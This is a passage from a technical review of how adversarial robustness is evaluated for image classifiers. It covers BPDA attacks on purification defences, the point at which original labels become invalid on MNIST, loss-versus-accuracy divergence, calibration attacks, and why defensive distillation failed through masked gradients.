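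Kabilan and colleagues ran BPDA against VectorDefense for 50 steps, and the attack succeeded. Its mean L2 change was 5.30, compared with 2.97 without the defence, and they concluded that fooling the defended network takes a large distortion. That conclusion is doubtful because both averages include only successful attacks and come from PGD, which limits the change to each pixel but does not try to keep the L2 size small. On another undefended MNIST network, Athalye and colleagues needed a mean change of only 1.45, about half of 2.97. If PGD changed the images that much more than necessary without the defence, it may have done so with the defence too. Athalye and colleagues also found that BPDA often needs extra steps because each gradient is slightly wrong, and they ran between 100 and 10,000 steps.

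The test has no pixel budget, so it does not supply the missing curve either. Kabilan and colleagues did not try an adaptive pixel attack, which could add white pixels in clumps of five or more, or next to an existing stroke, so that the speckle filter would not remove them.

The other defences in the VectorDefense comparison have done badly against adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues tested a group of defences that included quilting and grey-level reduction on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reduced the accuracy of the strongest to 0%. They also attacked PixelDefend, which replaces the input with a nearby image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. At an L∞ budget of 0.031, BPDA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from a reported 46% to 9%.

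Defense-GAN was harder to break. Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial images that the generator could produce, since a perfect search would return such images unchanged. They found one for every digit they tried, with a mean change only 1.46 times what an undefended network required. But the defence's search is imperfect, and it changed the images slightly, which undid the attack. They then used BPDA, which lowered accuracy only to 55%. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) also searched among the generator's images, but looked for ones that stay adversarial on average when random noise is added. This lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% at the same budget, an L2 size of about 4.0. Defense-GAN, which had the best result under the Carlini-Wagner attack in the grey-box table, therefore had almost no accuracy against an attacker who knew about it.

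### Newer purifiers

Many recent purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it over many steps with a trained network. BPDA in its simplest form is a poor test of them because it assumes that g(x) is close to x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring filters and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter it considerably. Against diffusion purifiers, the attack therefore follows a misleading gradient.

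The alternative is to compute the exact gradient through every step, which normally takes a lot of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a method whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps, and argues that approximate gradients can make purifiers look more robust than they are. In *TARO* (2026), a diffusion purifier from 2022 scores 51.25% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT. Three networks trained on adversarial examples score between 64.95% and 66.01% in the same comparison, though the purifier is more accurate on original images.

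In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on several compression models, using ImageNet photographs. One model has a setting for how realistic its reconstructions look. With low realism, accuracy was 16.3% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, 8.6% at 8/255 and 4.1% at 16/255. With high realism, it was 34.5%, 21.2% and 8.0%. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions are harder to attack and that masked gradients are not the reason. Their attacks used only ten PGD steps by default, so stronger attacks might lower these figures. All their curves fall as the budget grows, unlike the VectorDefense curves.

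An accuracy curve can fall as the budget grows and still overstate a defence's robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked diffusion purifiers on web-shop pages that an AI agent uses to make a decision. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. To check for masked gradients, the study raised the budget to 128/255 on ten pages. That budget is large enough to turn every page the same grey, yet two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. Unless the agent would score that well on a blank page, even this attack did not reach the worst case.

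### When the digit itself changes

Every accuracy in the sweep is measured against the original label, a choice that becomes questionable at 40 pixels. Kabilan and colleagues show a 6 that looks like a 0 after JSMA has added white pixels. VectorDefense removes the specks and produces a clean 0, which is scored as an error, while Defense-GAN turns the image back into a 6, which is scored as correct. Some of Defense-GAN's lead at this budget may therefore come from images on which a person would agree with VectorDefense.

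Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They looked for the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where the digit changes but the network's answer does not. The first step of VectorDefense, rounding to black and white, makes such cases easy to build. For example, a 1 and a 4 can become the same image after rounding if the extra strokes of the 4 are a grey just below the cutoff.

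*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a way to change the digit in an image by altering few pixels. The method searches the training set for the image of another class that is closest to a test image, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters into the test image. The paper reports a test of 100 such images with 40 people. For 55 of the images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The median change among these 55 was 25 pixels.

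So at least half of the 55, or 28 of the 100 digits, turned into a different digit with 25 pixels or fewer. If the original labels counted as correct, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most 72% on these 100 digits in a worst-case test at 25 pixels. The true limit is probably lower, because the search does not always find the smallest change. A classifier with a higher worst-case score would be giving the original label to some images that people read as a different digit.

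Defences do ignore such changes. On the images whose digit had changed, an undefended network agreed with the people 80% of the time, compared with only 38% for the defence by Bafna and colleagues, which had a reported accuracy of 77.7% at 55 pixels.

Whether people can still recognise a digit depends on which pixels change, not just how many. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* reports that people correctly named 90% of digits in JSMA images when the attack had changed fewer than 112 pixels (14.29% of the image). Above that threshold they named 71% correctly, compared with 95.3% for original images. Scattered white specks are easy to ignore, but 25 pixels in the right place can close a loop or remove a stroke. Faint changes, such as those the Carlini-Wagner attack makes at large budgets, are probably even easier to ignore.

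For worst-case claims on MNIST, it is reasonable to stop trusting the original labels at a budget of about 25 pixels. In the VectorDefense sweep, the budgets of 8, 16 and 24 are below that point, and 32, 40 and 48 are above it. At the larger budgets, an evaluator can show a sample of the attacked images to people, score the classifier against the digit they see, and report separately the images on which the viewers disagree.

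## Attacks on confidence: loss rises and accuracy holds

In the MNIST sweep by Bafna and colleagues, raising the budget from 30 to 50 pixels lowered accuracy on attacked images from 41.0% to 29.9% and nearly doubled the loss, from 6.03 to 11.15. An attack can also raise the loss without changing accuracy, by making the classifier less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones. This harms anyone who relies on the classifier's probabilities, and it sometimes means that accuracy would fall at a slightly larger budget.

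### What loss and accuracy imply about each other

The probabilities of ten classes add up to one, so the highest is at least 1/10. On a correctly classified image, the true class has the highest probability, so the loss is at most ln 10, or 2.303. On a misclassified image, another class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 1/2. The loss is then at least ln 2, or 0.693, and has no upper limit. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits for any number of classes K, with ln K in place of ln 10.

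The margin m gives tighter limits. The loss equals ln(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_y)), where y is the true class and the sum runs over the nine others. The largest of the nine terms is e⁻ᵐ, and the other eight lie between 0 and e⁻ᵐ, so

ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + 9e⁻ᵐ)

At a margin of 0 this gives 0.693 and 2.303 again. At a margin of 3 the loss is between 0.05 and 0.37, and at −8 it is between 8.0 and 10.2.

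Each error adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so the error rate is at most the mean loss divided by 0.693. On original MNIST images, Bafna and colleagues measured a mean loss of 0.05, which allows an error rate of up to 7.2%, and the actual rate was 1.3%. Once the mean loss reaches 0.693, the limit is 100% and no longer constrains the error rate.

A classifier that ignored the image and gave every class a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.303 at every budget. A mean loss above 2.303 is therefore worse than that of a uniform guess, even if accuracy is well above chance. At 30 pixels the attacked network still classified 41% of the images correctly, but its loss was 6.03.

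The limits also allow an estimate of the loss on misclassified images from published totals. At 30 pixels, the 41% of images classified correctly contributed between 0 and 0.94 to the mean loss of 6.03, so the other 59% had a mean loss between 8.6 and 10.2. At 50 pixels, the same calculation gives between 14.9 and 15.9. If the loss per misclassified image had stayed at 10.2, the extra errors would have raised the overall mean to at most 7.9, but the measured value was 11.15. Most of the rise therefore came from higher losses on misclassified images rather than from their greater number.

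A loss of 15 or 16 is also close to 16.1, the cap in the earlier example of software that clips probabilities. If Bafna and colleagues used such software, their loss curve could hardly rise any further, which may be one reason it levels off at 50 pixels.

Loss and accuracy can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose one classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11 on every image and splits the rest evenly, so that each other class gets just under 0.10. It is always right, but its loss is 2.21. A second classifier that gives the true class 0.49 and one other class 0.51 has a loss of only 0.71, although it is always wrong. Le and colleagues prove that, under attack at any budget above zero, a classifier with perfect accuracy can have a higher worst-case loss than one that gets almost everything wrong. On CIFAR-10, they also found pairs of trained networks that the two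 measures rank in opposite orders.

The same problem affects attacks. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can prefer an altered image that the classifier gets right to one that it gets wrong. Loss can then rise while accuracy holds simply because the attack has the wrong objective. Their alternative attack maximises the difference between each wrong class's logit and the true class's logit, then keeps the altered image with the largest difference. On CIFAR-10 it matched AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. To estimate both worst-case curves, an evaluation should therefore maximise this difference for the accuracy curve and cross-entropy for the loss curve.

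### A thousand images

Suppose a classifier gets the same 990 of 1,000 images right before and after an attack. The attack lowers the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 on those images and from 0.2 to 0.001 on the other 10.

| Images | Number | True-class probability | Loss per image | Contribution to mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 990 | 0.99 → 0.60 | 0.010 → 0.511 | 0.010 → 0.506 |
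| Wrong | 10 | 0.2 → 0.001 | 1.609 → 6.908 | 0.016 → 0.069 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 0.026 → 0.575 |

Accuracy stays at 99% while the mean loss grows 22-fold. The error limit rises from 3.8% to 83%, although the actual error rate stays at 1%.

Shrinking margins on the correctly classified images account for 90% of the increase in loss, and the classifier's growing confidence in its existing errors accounts for the other 10%. In software that caps the loss at 16.1 per image, growing confidence in the errors could not have produced most of this increase, because ten images can add at most 0.16 to the mean.

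Accuracy can also hold because new errors and corrections cancel out. Suppose that, starting from the original probabilities, five correctly classified images become wrong, with a true-class probability of 0.001, five misclassified images become correct, with a true-class probability of 0.60, and nothing else changes. Accuracy is still 99%, but the mean loss rises from 0.026 to 0.055, because each new error adds 6.9 to the total and each correction removes only 1.1. A worst-case attacker would never correct an error, since leaving the image alone would do more harm, but a grey-box attack or a purification can correct one by accident.

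### Splitting the loss by correctness

To find out which of these effects is at work, an evaluator can plot the mean loss separately for correct and misclassified images at each budget. This is easy to misread, because images move from one group to the other. Take eleven images:

| Images | Loss at smaller budget | Loss at larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, correct at both | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| One, correct and then wrong | 1.00 | 1.20 |
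| One, wrong at both | 3.00 | 3.10 |

Every image's loss rises, and the overall mean rises from 0.45 to 0.49. Yet the mean over correctly classified images falls from 0.19 to 0.12, because the one with the highest loss is now misclassified. The mean over misclassified images also falls, from 3.00 to 2.15, because that image has a lower loss than the one that was already misclassified.

Sorting the images by their result at both budgets avoids the problem. This gives four fixed groups: correct at both, wrong at both, correct then wrong, and wrong then correct. The change in mean loss is the sum of the changes in each group's mean loss, weighted by the group's share of the images. The change in accuracy depends only on the last two groups. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, count the images in those two groups to compare stages of training.

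Margins show more precisely than the loss how close the correct images are to being misclassified. In the thousand-image example, a true-class probability of 0.99 corresponds to a margin between 4.6 and 6.8, depending on how the other classes share the remaining 0.01. At 0.60 the margin is between 0.4 and 2.6. It is useful to plot several percentiles of the margin at each budget, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th and 95th. If the upper percentiles fall towards zero, correct images are getting closer to misclassification, and if the lowest ones fall further below zero, existing errors are getting worse. These plots can be compared between budgets for one network, but not between networks with different logit scales. They need only the ten logits for each image at each budget, so no further attacks are required.

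### An attack that leaves every label unchanged

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that damages a network's confidence and by construction never changes its answer. They called it ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. Confidence here is the probability of the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is correct. For each image, ACE works as follows:

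1. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.
4. If no step keeps the label, return the original image.

They tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10. These are the mean losses for two networks at the same L∞ budgets:

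| Budget ε | ResNet50 on ImageNet (accuracy 76.01%) | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (accuracy 94.98%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.963 | 0.229 |
| 0.00005 | 1.037 | 0.239 |
| 0.0005 | 1.639 | 0.331 |
| 0.005 | 3.237 | 0.728 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. The largest budget, 0.005, is only slightly more than one of the 256 grey levels, but it more than triples the loss on ImageNet.

Accuracy stays constant because ACE discards any step that changes a label, so it is not evidence of robustness. At a budget of 0.005 on ImageNet, the changes ACE kept had an average size of 0.0022, or 45% of the budget. Images that kept their label at the first attempt used the full budget, so at least 55% must have changed label at that attempt, and an ordinary attack would have kept those changes.

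The loss does not always rise with the budget either. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the same ResNet50 without access to it, using gradients from ten other networks, the loss fell from 2.615 at a budget of 0.005 to 2.494 at 0.05, so the attack did not find the worst case at the larger budget. They suggest that a single large step can overshoot and that an attack with many small steps might fix this.

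The damage matters most in a system that accepts only confident answers. Suppose the system in the thousand-image example accepts answers with at least 0.9 confidence and sends the rest to a person. Before the attack, it accepts the 990 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. After the attack, it rejects all 990 correct answers, and if the classifier puts almost all of its remaining probability on one wrong class, the system accepts the 10 errors. Accuracy among the accepted answers then falls from 100% to zero, while accuracy over all images stays at 99%.

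Galil and El-Yaniv measured nearly this outcome on EfficientNetB0, another ImageNet network. With a budget of 0.005, almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong. For ResNet50, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, rose from 7.0% to 55.5%.

Combining several networks helped somewhat. At the same budget, the loss of an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks rose from 0.871 to 2.103, while the single network's loss reached 3.237. Training on adversarial examples made little difference at a budget of 0.005, where one EfficientNetB0 trained this way reached a loss of 2.537 and the ordinary version reached 2.837. Galil and El-Yaniv think this is because such training focuses on large changes that cause errors, whereas ACE needs only small changes.

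### Calibration attacks

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images for which its confidence is 0.8. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four ways of breaking this match without changing any predicted label. Their attack takes many small steps and keeps a step only if it improves the attacker's objective and preserves that label. The results below are for a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 88.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of images with similar confidence.

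| Attack | Effect on confidence | Calibration error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | Lowers it | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it on correct images, raises it on wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | Moves it towards a random value | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The overconfidence attack does the least harm because the network is usually right, so a confidence of 0.996 is only about 12 points above its accuracy. In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack could raise the calibration error to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. This would require a confidence of 1 in every wrong answer and barely 1/K in every correct one. Here the limit is 0.991, and Obadinma and colleagues attribute the attack's shortfall to the limited number of attack steps.

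Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For images with a confidence of about 90%, the black-box attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by at least ten points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. The softmax function is probably part of the reason. If p is the confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)) changes by 0.9 when p falls from 90% to the 77.9% that the confidence-lowering attack reached, and by 2.4 when p rises from 90% to 99%.

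These are calibration errors, and a loss curve could look quite different. An overconfidence attack lowers the loss on correct images and usually raises it on wrong ones. If it changed the true-class probability in the thousand-image example to 0.999 on correct images and 0.001 on wrong ones, the mean loss would rise only from 0.026 to 0.070. An underconfidence attack raises the loss on correct images but can lower it on wrong ones by moving some probability back to the true class.

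Monitoring accuracy cannot reveal any of these attacks, and detectors designed for ordinary adversarial examples are less reliable against them. On CIFAR-100, one detector scored 100 at distinguishing images altered by an ordinary black-box attack from unaltered ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 70.5 on the underconfidence version of the same attack and 52.3 on the overconfidence version.

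The best overall defence that Obadinma and colleagues tested was one of their own, which maps low confidence scores to higher ones. It relies on the classifier usually being right. On a misclassified image, it would increase confidence in the wrong answer, so a test of this defence should report the loss on misclassified images separately.

A practical weakness of ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack is that the attacker must know the true labels. Underconfidence and overconfidence attacks do not need them, as *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes. An attacker could, for example, make a medical system unsure about every patient without knowing any diagnosis. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) removes the requirement by treating high confidence before the attack as a sign that the answer is correct.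 In its tests on models that answer questions about images, the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one was between 26% and 46% after the attack, which is worse than random.

Other recent work extends these attacks or defends against them. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) develops a calibration attack for networks that classify graph nodes. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) generates images that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence, and adds them to the training data. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates guaranteed upper limits on how much miscalibration an attack within an L2 budget can cause in medical image classifiers. Testing with attacks cannot establish such a limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where others failed.

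### When the attack stops

Two attacks with the same budget can produce the same accuracy but very different losses, depending on when they stop. Suppose an image has a margin of 3.5, each step of an attack lowers the margin by 1, and only one wrong class has a significant probability. An attack that stops at the first misclassification takes four steps and ends at a margin of −0.5, with a loss of 0.97. An attack that always takes 20 steps causes the same single error but ends at a margin of −16.5, with a loss of 16.5.

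If the final step is small, an attack of the first kind leaves every image it succeeds on with a margin just below zero. With ten classes, the loss on each of these images is roughly between 0.69 and 2.30. When accuracy reaches zero, the mean loss is in that range too, and the loss curve flattens because the attack has stopped and a larger budget cannot raise the loss much.

Bafna and colleagues' results on MNIST fit both patterns. After correction for the probable averaging over ten classes, the loss under their minimum-norm attack is 1.15, within the expected range. Under JSMA at 50 pixels, the mean loss on misclassified images was at least 14.9, so that attack probably kept changing pixels long after the network's prediction had changed.

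Researchers use early stopping for different reasons. *PGD-Imp* (2024) stops at the first misclassification to keep the change hard to see. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) stops early to create milder training examples. A setting controls how far PGD continues after the first misclassification, with ordinary PGD at one extreme. Early stopping also works for measuring the accuracy of an undefended network, since further steps cannot add another error on the same image. It is a poor choice for a grey-box test of a purification defence, which can easily repair an image that is only just over the decision boundary.

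Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop PGD when it starts to cycle through images it has already produced. This saves time and gives exactly the same estimate of robustness as a full run. For a loss curve, the program should also save the highest loss reached, because the loss may vary within the cycle.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed the loss through all 20 steps of PGD on Fashion-MNIST. The study used a small convolutional network, trained once on ordinary images and twice on a mixture of ordinary and attacked ones. The ordinary network typically failed at the first step, while PGD went on to raise its loss. These are the accuracies of the three networks, in per cent:

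| Training | Original images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With attacks at ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| With attacks at ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

At the end of the attack at ε = 0.1, the two networks trained on attacked images had similar mean losses, 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, but at ε = 0.2 they were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule compares the losses at ε = 0.1 with the accuracies at ε = 0.2 and concludes that loss does not reliably distinguish robust networks from weaker ones. The comparison shows only that neither loss nor accuracy at one budget predicts accuracy at twice that budget. Testing Durgule's conclusion would require the losses at ε = 0.2, which the paper does not report.

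The losses and accuracies also come from different tests. Durgule calculated the losses from one random start on 3,000 images that each network had classified correctly before the attack, and the accuracies from the worst of three starts on all 10,000 test images. Anyone plotting both measures in a sweep should calculate them on the same images and state whether both used the same attacked versions.

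### The same divergence during training

Loss and accuracy can diverge even in ordinary training, with no attacker involved. In 2017, Guo and colleagues linked poor calibration to rising test loss. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured test loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. After the 150th epoch, the mean test loss rose markedly. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling.

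This happens because the network can keep lowering its training loss after it has learned to classify the training images correctly. It does so by scaling up all its logits, which leaves its answers the same but also makes it more confident in its test errors. Soudry and colleagues had proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If the classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, its logits keep growing while the direction of its weights converges.

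The effect is easy to reproduce. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), three more passes through the training data lowered accuracy on held-out images only from 74.77% to 73.60%, while the loss on those images rose from its minimum to 1.13. Accuracy can even improve as loss rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that language models trained repeatedly on the same text kept improving on multiple-choice tests while their loss on held-out text rose. To answer correctly on these tests, a model only needs to give the correct option a lower loss than the others.

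Measuring the loss separately on correctly classified and misclassified images distinguishes this kind of divergence from ACE. In Mukhoti and colleagues' network, the loss fell on correctly classified images and rose on misclassified ones, whereas ACE is designed to raise it on both.

### When a rising loss is a warning

When the loss rises on images that the classifier still gets right, their margins are shrinking, and a slightly larger budget is likely to turn some of them into errors. An evaluator can test this with data from the sweep by taking the tenth of correct images with the smallest margins at one budget and comparing their failure rate at the next budget with that of the other correct images. If they fail no more often than the rest, small margins are not a useful warning for that network and attack. A flat loss curve does not prove that a defence is safe, because a defence that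 masks gradients can keep the loss low until someone uses a better attack.

The rise in loss is harmless if the application uses only the predicted label and the rise comes from images the model already misclassified, since those images cannot add to the error count again. Most of the increase in Bafna and colleagues' loss between 30 and 50 pixels probably comes from such images, so it is a poor guide to how many more images would fail at 60. The same increase would be serious for a system that sends uncertain images to a person, because the model would be most confident about the errors the system most needs to catch.

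## Defensive distillation: a defence that changes the scale of the loss

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number leaves every predicted class unchanged but changes the loss on every image. A large enough number can also make gradient-based attacks fail. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, had this effect by accident, and for about eight months it seemed to stop nearly all pixel attacks on MNIST.

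### Training at one temperature, testing at another

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks: a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one gives, not just from the correct labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the method as a defence. Their softmax first divides every logit by a temperature T, so a high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps:

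1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at that temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than the labels. For a badly written 7, they might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on these probabilities to react less to small changes in the pixels. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the derivatives of the probabilities smaller.

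But to fit its training data at a temperature of 100, a network learns logits about 100 times larger, and step 4 then removes the division that had compensated for them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

### The first results

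Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA and stopped each attempt after 112 changed pixels, beyond which people start to misread the digits. They attacked 100 test images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

| Training temperature | Successful attacks on MNIST |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 24.67% |
| 10 | 6.78% |
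| 20 | 1.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% |

The last row amounts to four successes in 900 attempts. Distillation at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy on original images only slightly, from 99.51% to 99.05%.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated the average number of pixels an attacker must change. It rose from 12 pixels (1.55% of the image) to as many as 110 (14.08%). The second figure is suspiciously close to the attack's limit of 112 pixels. If they counted each failed attempt as 112 pixels, that average mostly reflects the limit rather than the number of changes needed to cause a misclassification.

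They saw further support in the gradients. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images after distillation at a temperature of 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence that distillation made the network smoother, and thought it unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also withstood FGSM.

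### Thirty-six pixels, then nineteen

Carlini and Wagner trained their own networks to the same design and modified JSMA. They divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, took derivatives of the resulting probabilities, and chose pixels one at a time with a simpler score. In a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they used the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. These are the results for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class:

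| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, as Papernot and colleagues ran it | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Modified JSMA | 86%, 45 pixels | 96.4%, 36.4 pixels |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100%, 16 pixels | 100%, 19 pixels |

In the second row the distilled network looks weaker than the ordinary one, but Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks, so the comparison does not show that distillation did harm. In the third row the distilled network looks slightly stronger, by three pixels. That difference may be a real gain or variation between two training runs, but it is a small fraction of the apparent improvement under JSMA.

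The second paper repeated the temperature experiment. As the temperature rose from 1 to 100, the success rate of JSMA dropped rapidly, as before. The average L2 distance that the paper's own attack needed did not change with temperature (correlation −0.05).

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the wrong class to lead by a chosen margin, and tested them on the distilled network. With a margin of 40, nearly all of them fooled it. A margin of 20 was enough when the examples were transferred between two ordinary networks.

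Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM work against distillation, and the second paper does not explain why. But that paper's L∞ attack succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.18 compared with 0.16 for the ordinary network, so FGSM's failure is weak evidence of robustness. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

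### Gradients that round to zero

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, give the gradient of the cross-entropy for an image of class y:

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong classes

If the network is very confident in the right answer, p_y is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so both terms are tiny. This would not stop PGD in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. But most networks run on 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

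The image of a 7 from the first section has a margin of 3. If distillation multiplied its logits by 83, the ratio of 482 to 5.8, the margin would be 249 and the probability of "9" about e⁻²⁴⁹, or 10⁻¹⁰⁸. The computer would store this as 0 and the probability of "7" as 1. The gradient would then be exactly zero, and PGD would never leave its starting point, however close a misclassified image might be. The extremely small gradients on CIFAR-10 therefore resulted from large logits rather than smoothness.

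When the network already misclassifies an image with high confidence, p_y is near 0 and the first term keeps its full size. The attack can therefore keep raising the loss on existing errors without changing the confident correct answers. In a sweep, accuracy would stay flat while the loss rose. This would reflect the attack's failure to reduce accuracy, though it could be mistaken for an attack on confidence.

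Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on another research group's CIFAR-10 network. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits doesn't change the network's predictions, but this step alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

The problem also arises without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary networks that were trained on ballot images and often output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 for the two classes.

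### The same answers with a different loss curve

The scale of the logits also affects the loss curve, even if the attack works perfectly. For example, in a two-class problem, every correctly classified image might have a margin of 2 and every misclassified one a margin of −2. The loss on an image with margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.127 for each correctly classified image and 2.127 for each misclassified one. Multiplying the logits by 5 changes the margins to 10 and −10 and the losses to 0.00005 and 10.00005.

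| Accuracy | Mean loss, original logits | Mean loss, logits × 5 | Mean loss, either network after fitting a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| 90% | 0.327 | 1.000 | 0.470 |
| 50% | 1.127 | 5.000 | 2.308 |

The two networks give the same answer to every image at every budget. Suppose their accuracy is 99% at budget 0 and falls as the budget grows. The second network's loss curve starts below the first one's, crosses it where accuracy is 98.4%, and ends far above it. Someone who compared the losses only at small budgets would conclude that the second network was better, while someone who compared them only at large budgets would conclude that it was worse.

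The crossing point depends on the size of the margins, but the pattern is general. Larger logits reduce the loss on correct answers, which was already small, and increase it on wrong ones, where it has no upper limit. The more errors an attack causes, the more the increase outweighs the reduction.

### Putting two systems on the same scale

The last column of the table shows the remedy. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) describes the standard method, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out data. Because T is positive, the predicted class never changes.

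In the example, the best temperature at 99% accuracy is the one that gives each answer a confidence of 0.99, which corresponds to a margin of ln 99, or 4.6. That temperature is T = 0.44 for the first network and T = 2.18 for the second. After dividing by these temperatures, both networks have margins of 4.6 and −4.6, and their loss curves are identical.

For a sweep, each system needs its own temperature, fitted on original images that have passed through the whole system, including any purification, and kept the same at every budget. The same 2025 paper also fits a separate temperature for each of ten levels of disturbance, which suits its purpose of explaining a network's answers. In a sweep, changing the temperature with the budget would hide some of the damage that the loss curve is meant to show, and a real defender would not know which temperature to use.

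On MNIST the fitted temperature can be imprecise, because it depends heavily on how confident the network is in its few errors. A network that is right on 99.5% of 5,000 held-out images makes only 25 errors. If it makes none, there is no best temperature, because a lower one always reduces the loss. Temperature scaling also corrects only the overall scale, so if a defence makes the network overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, a difference in loss will remain, and it may be real.

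Plots that compare the margins of two systems need the same correction, which means dividing each system's margins by its own temperature.

### Attack losses that ignore scale

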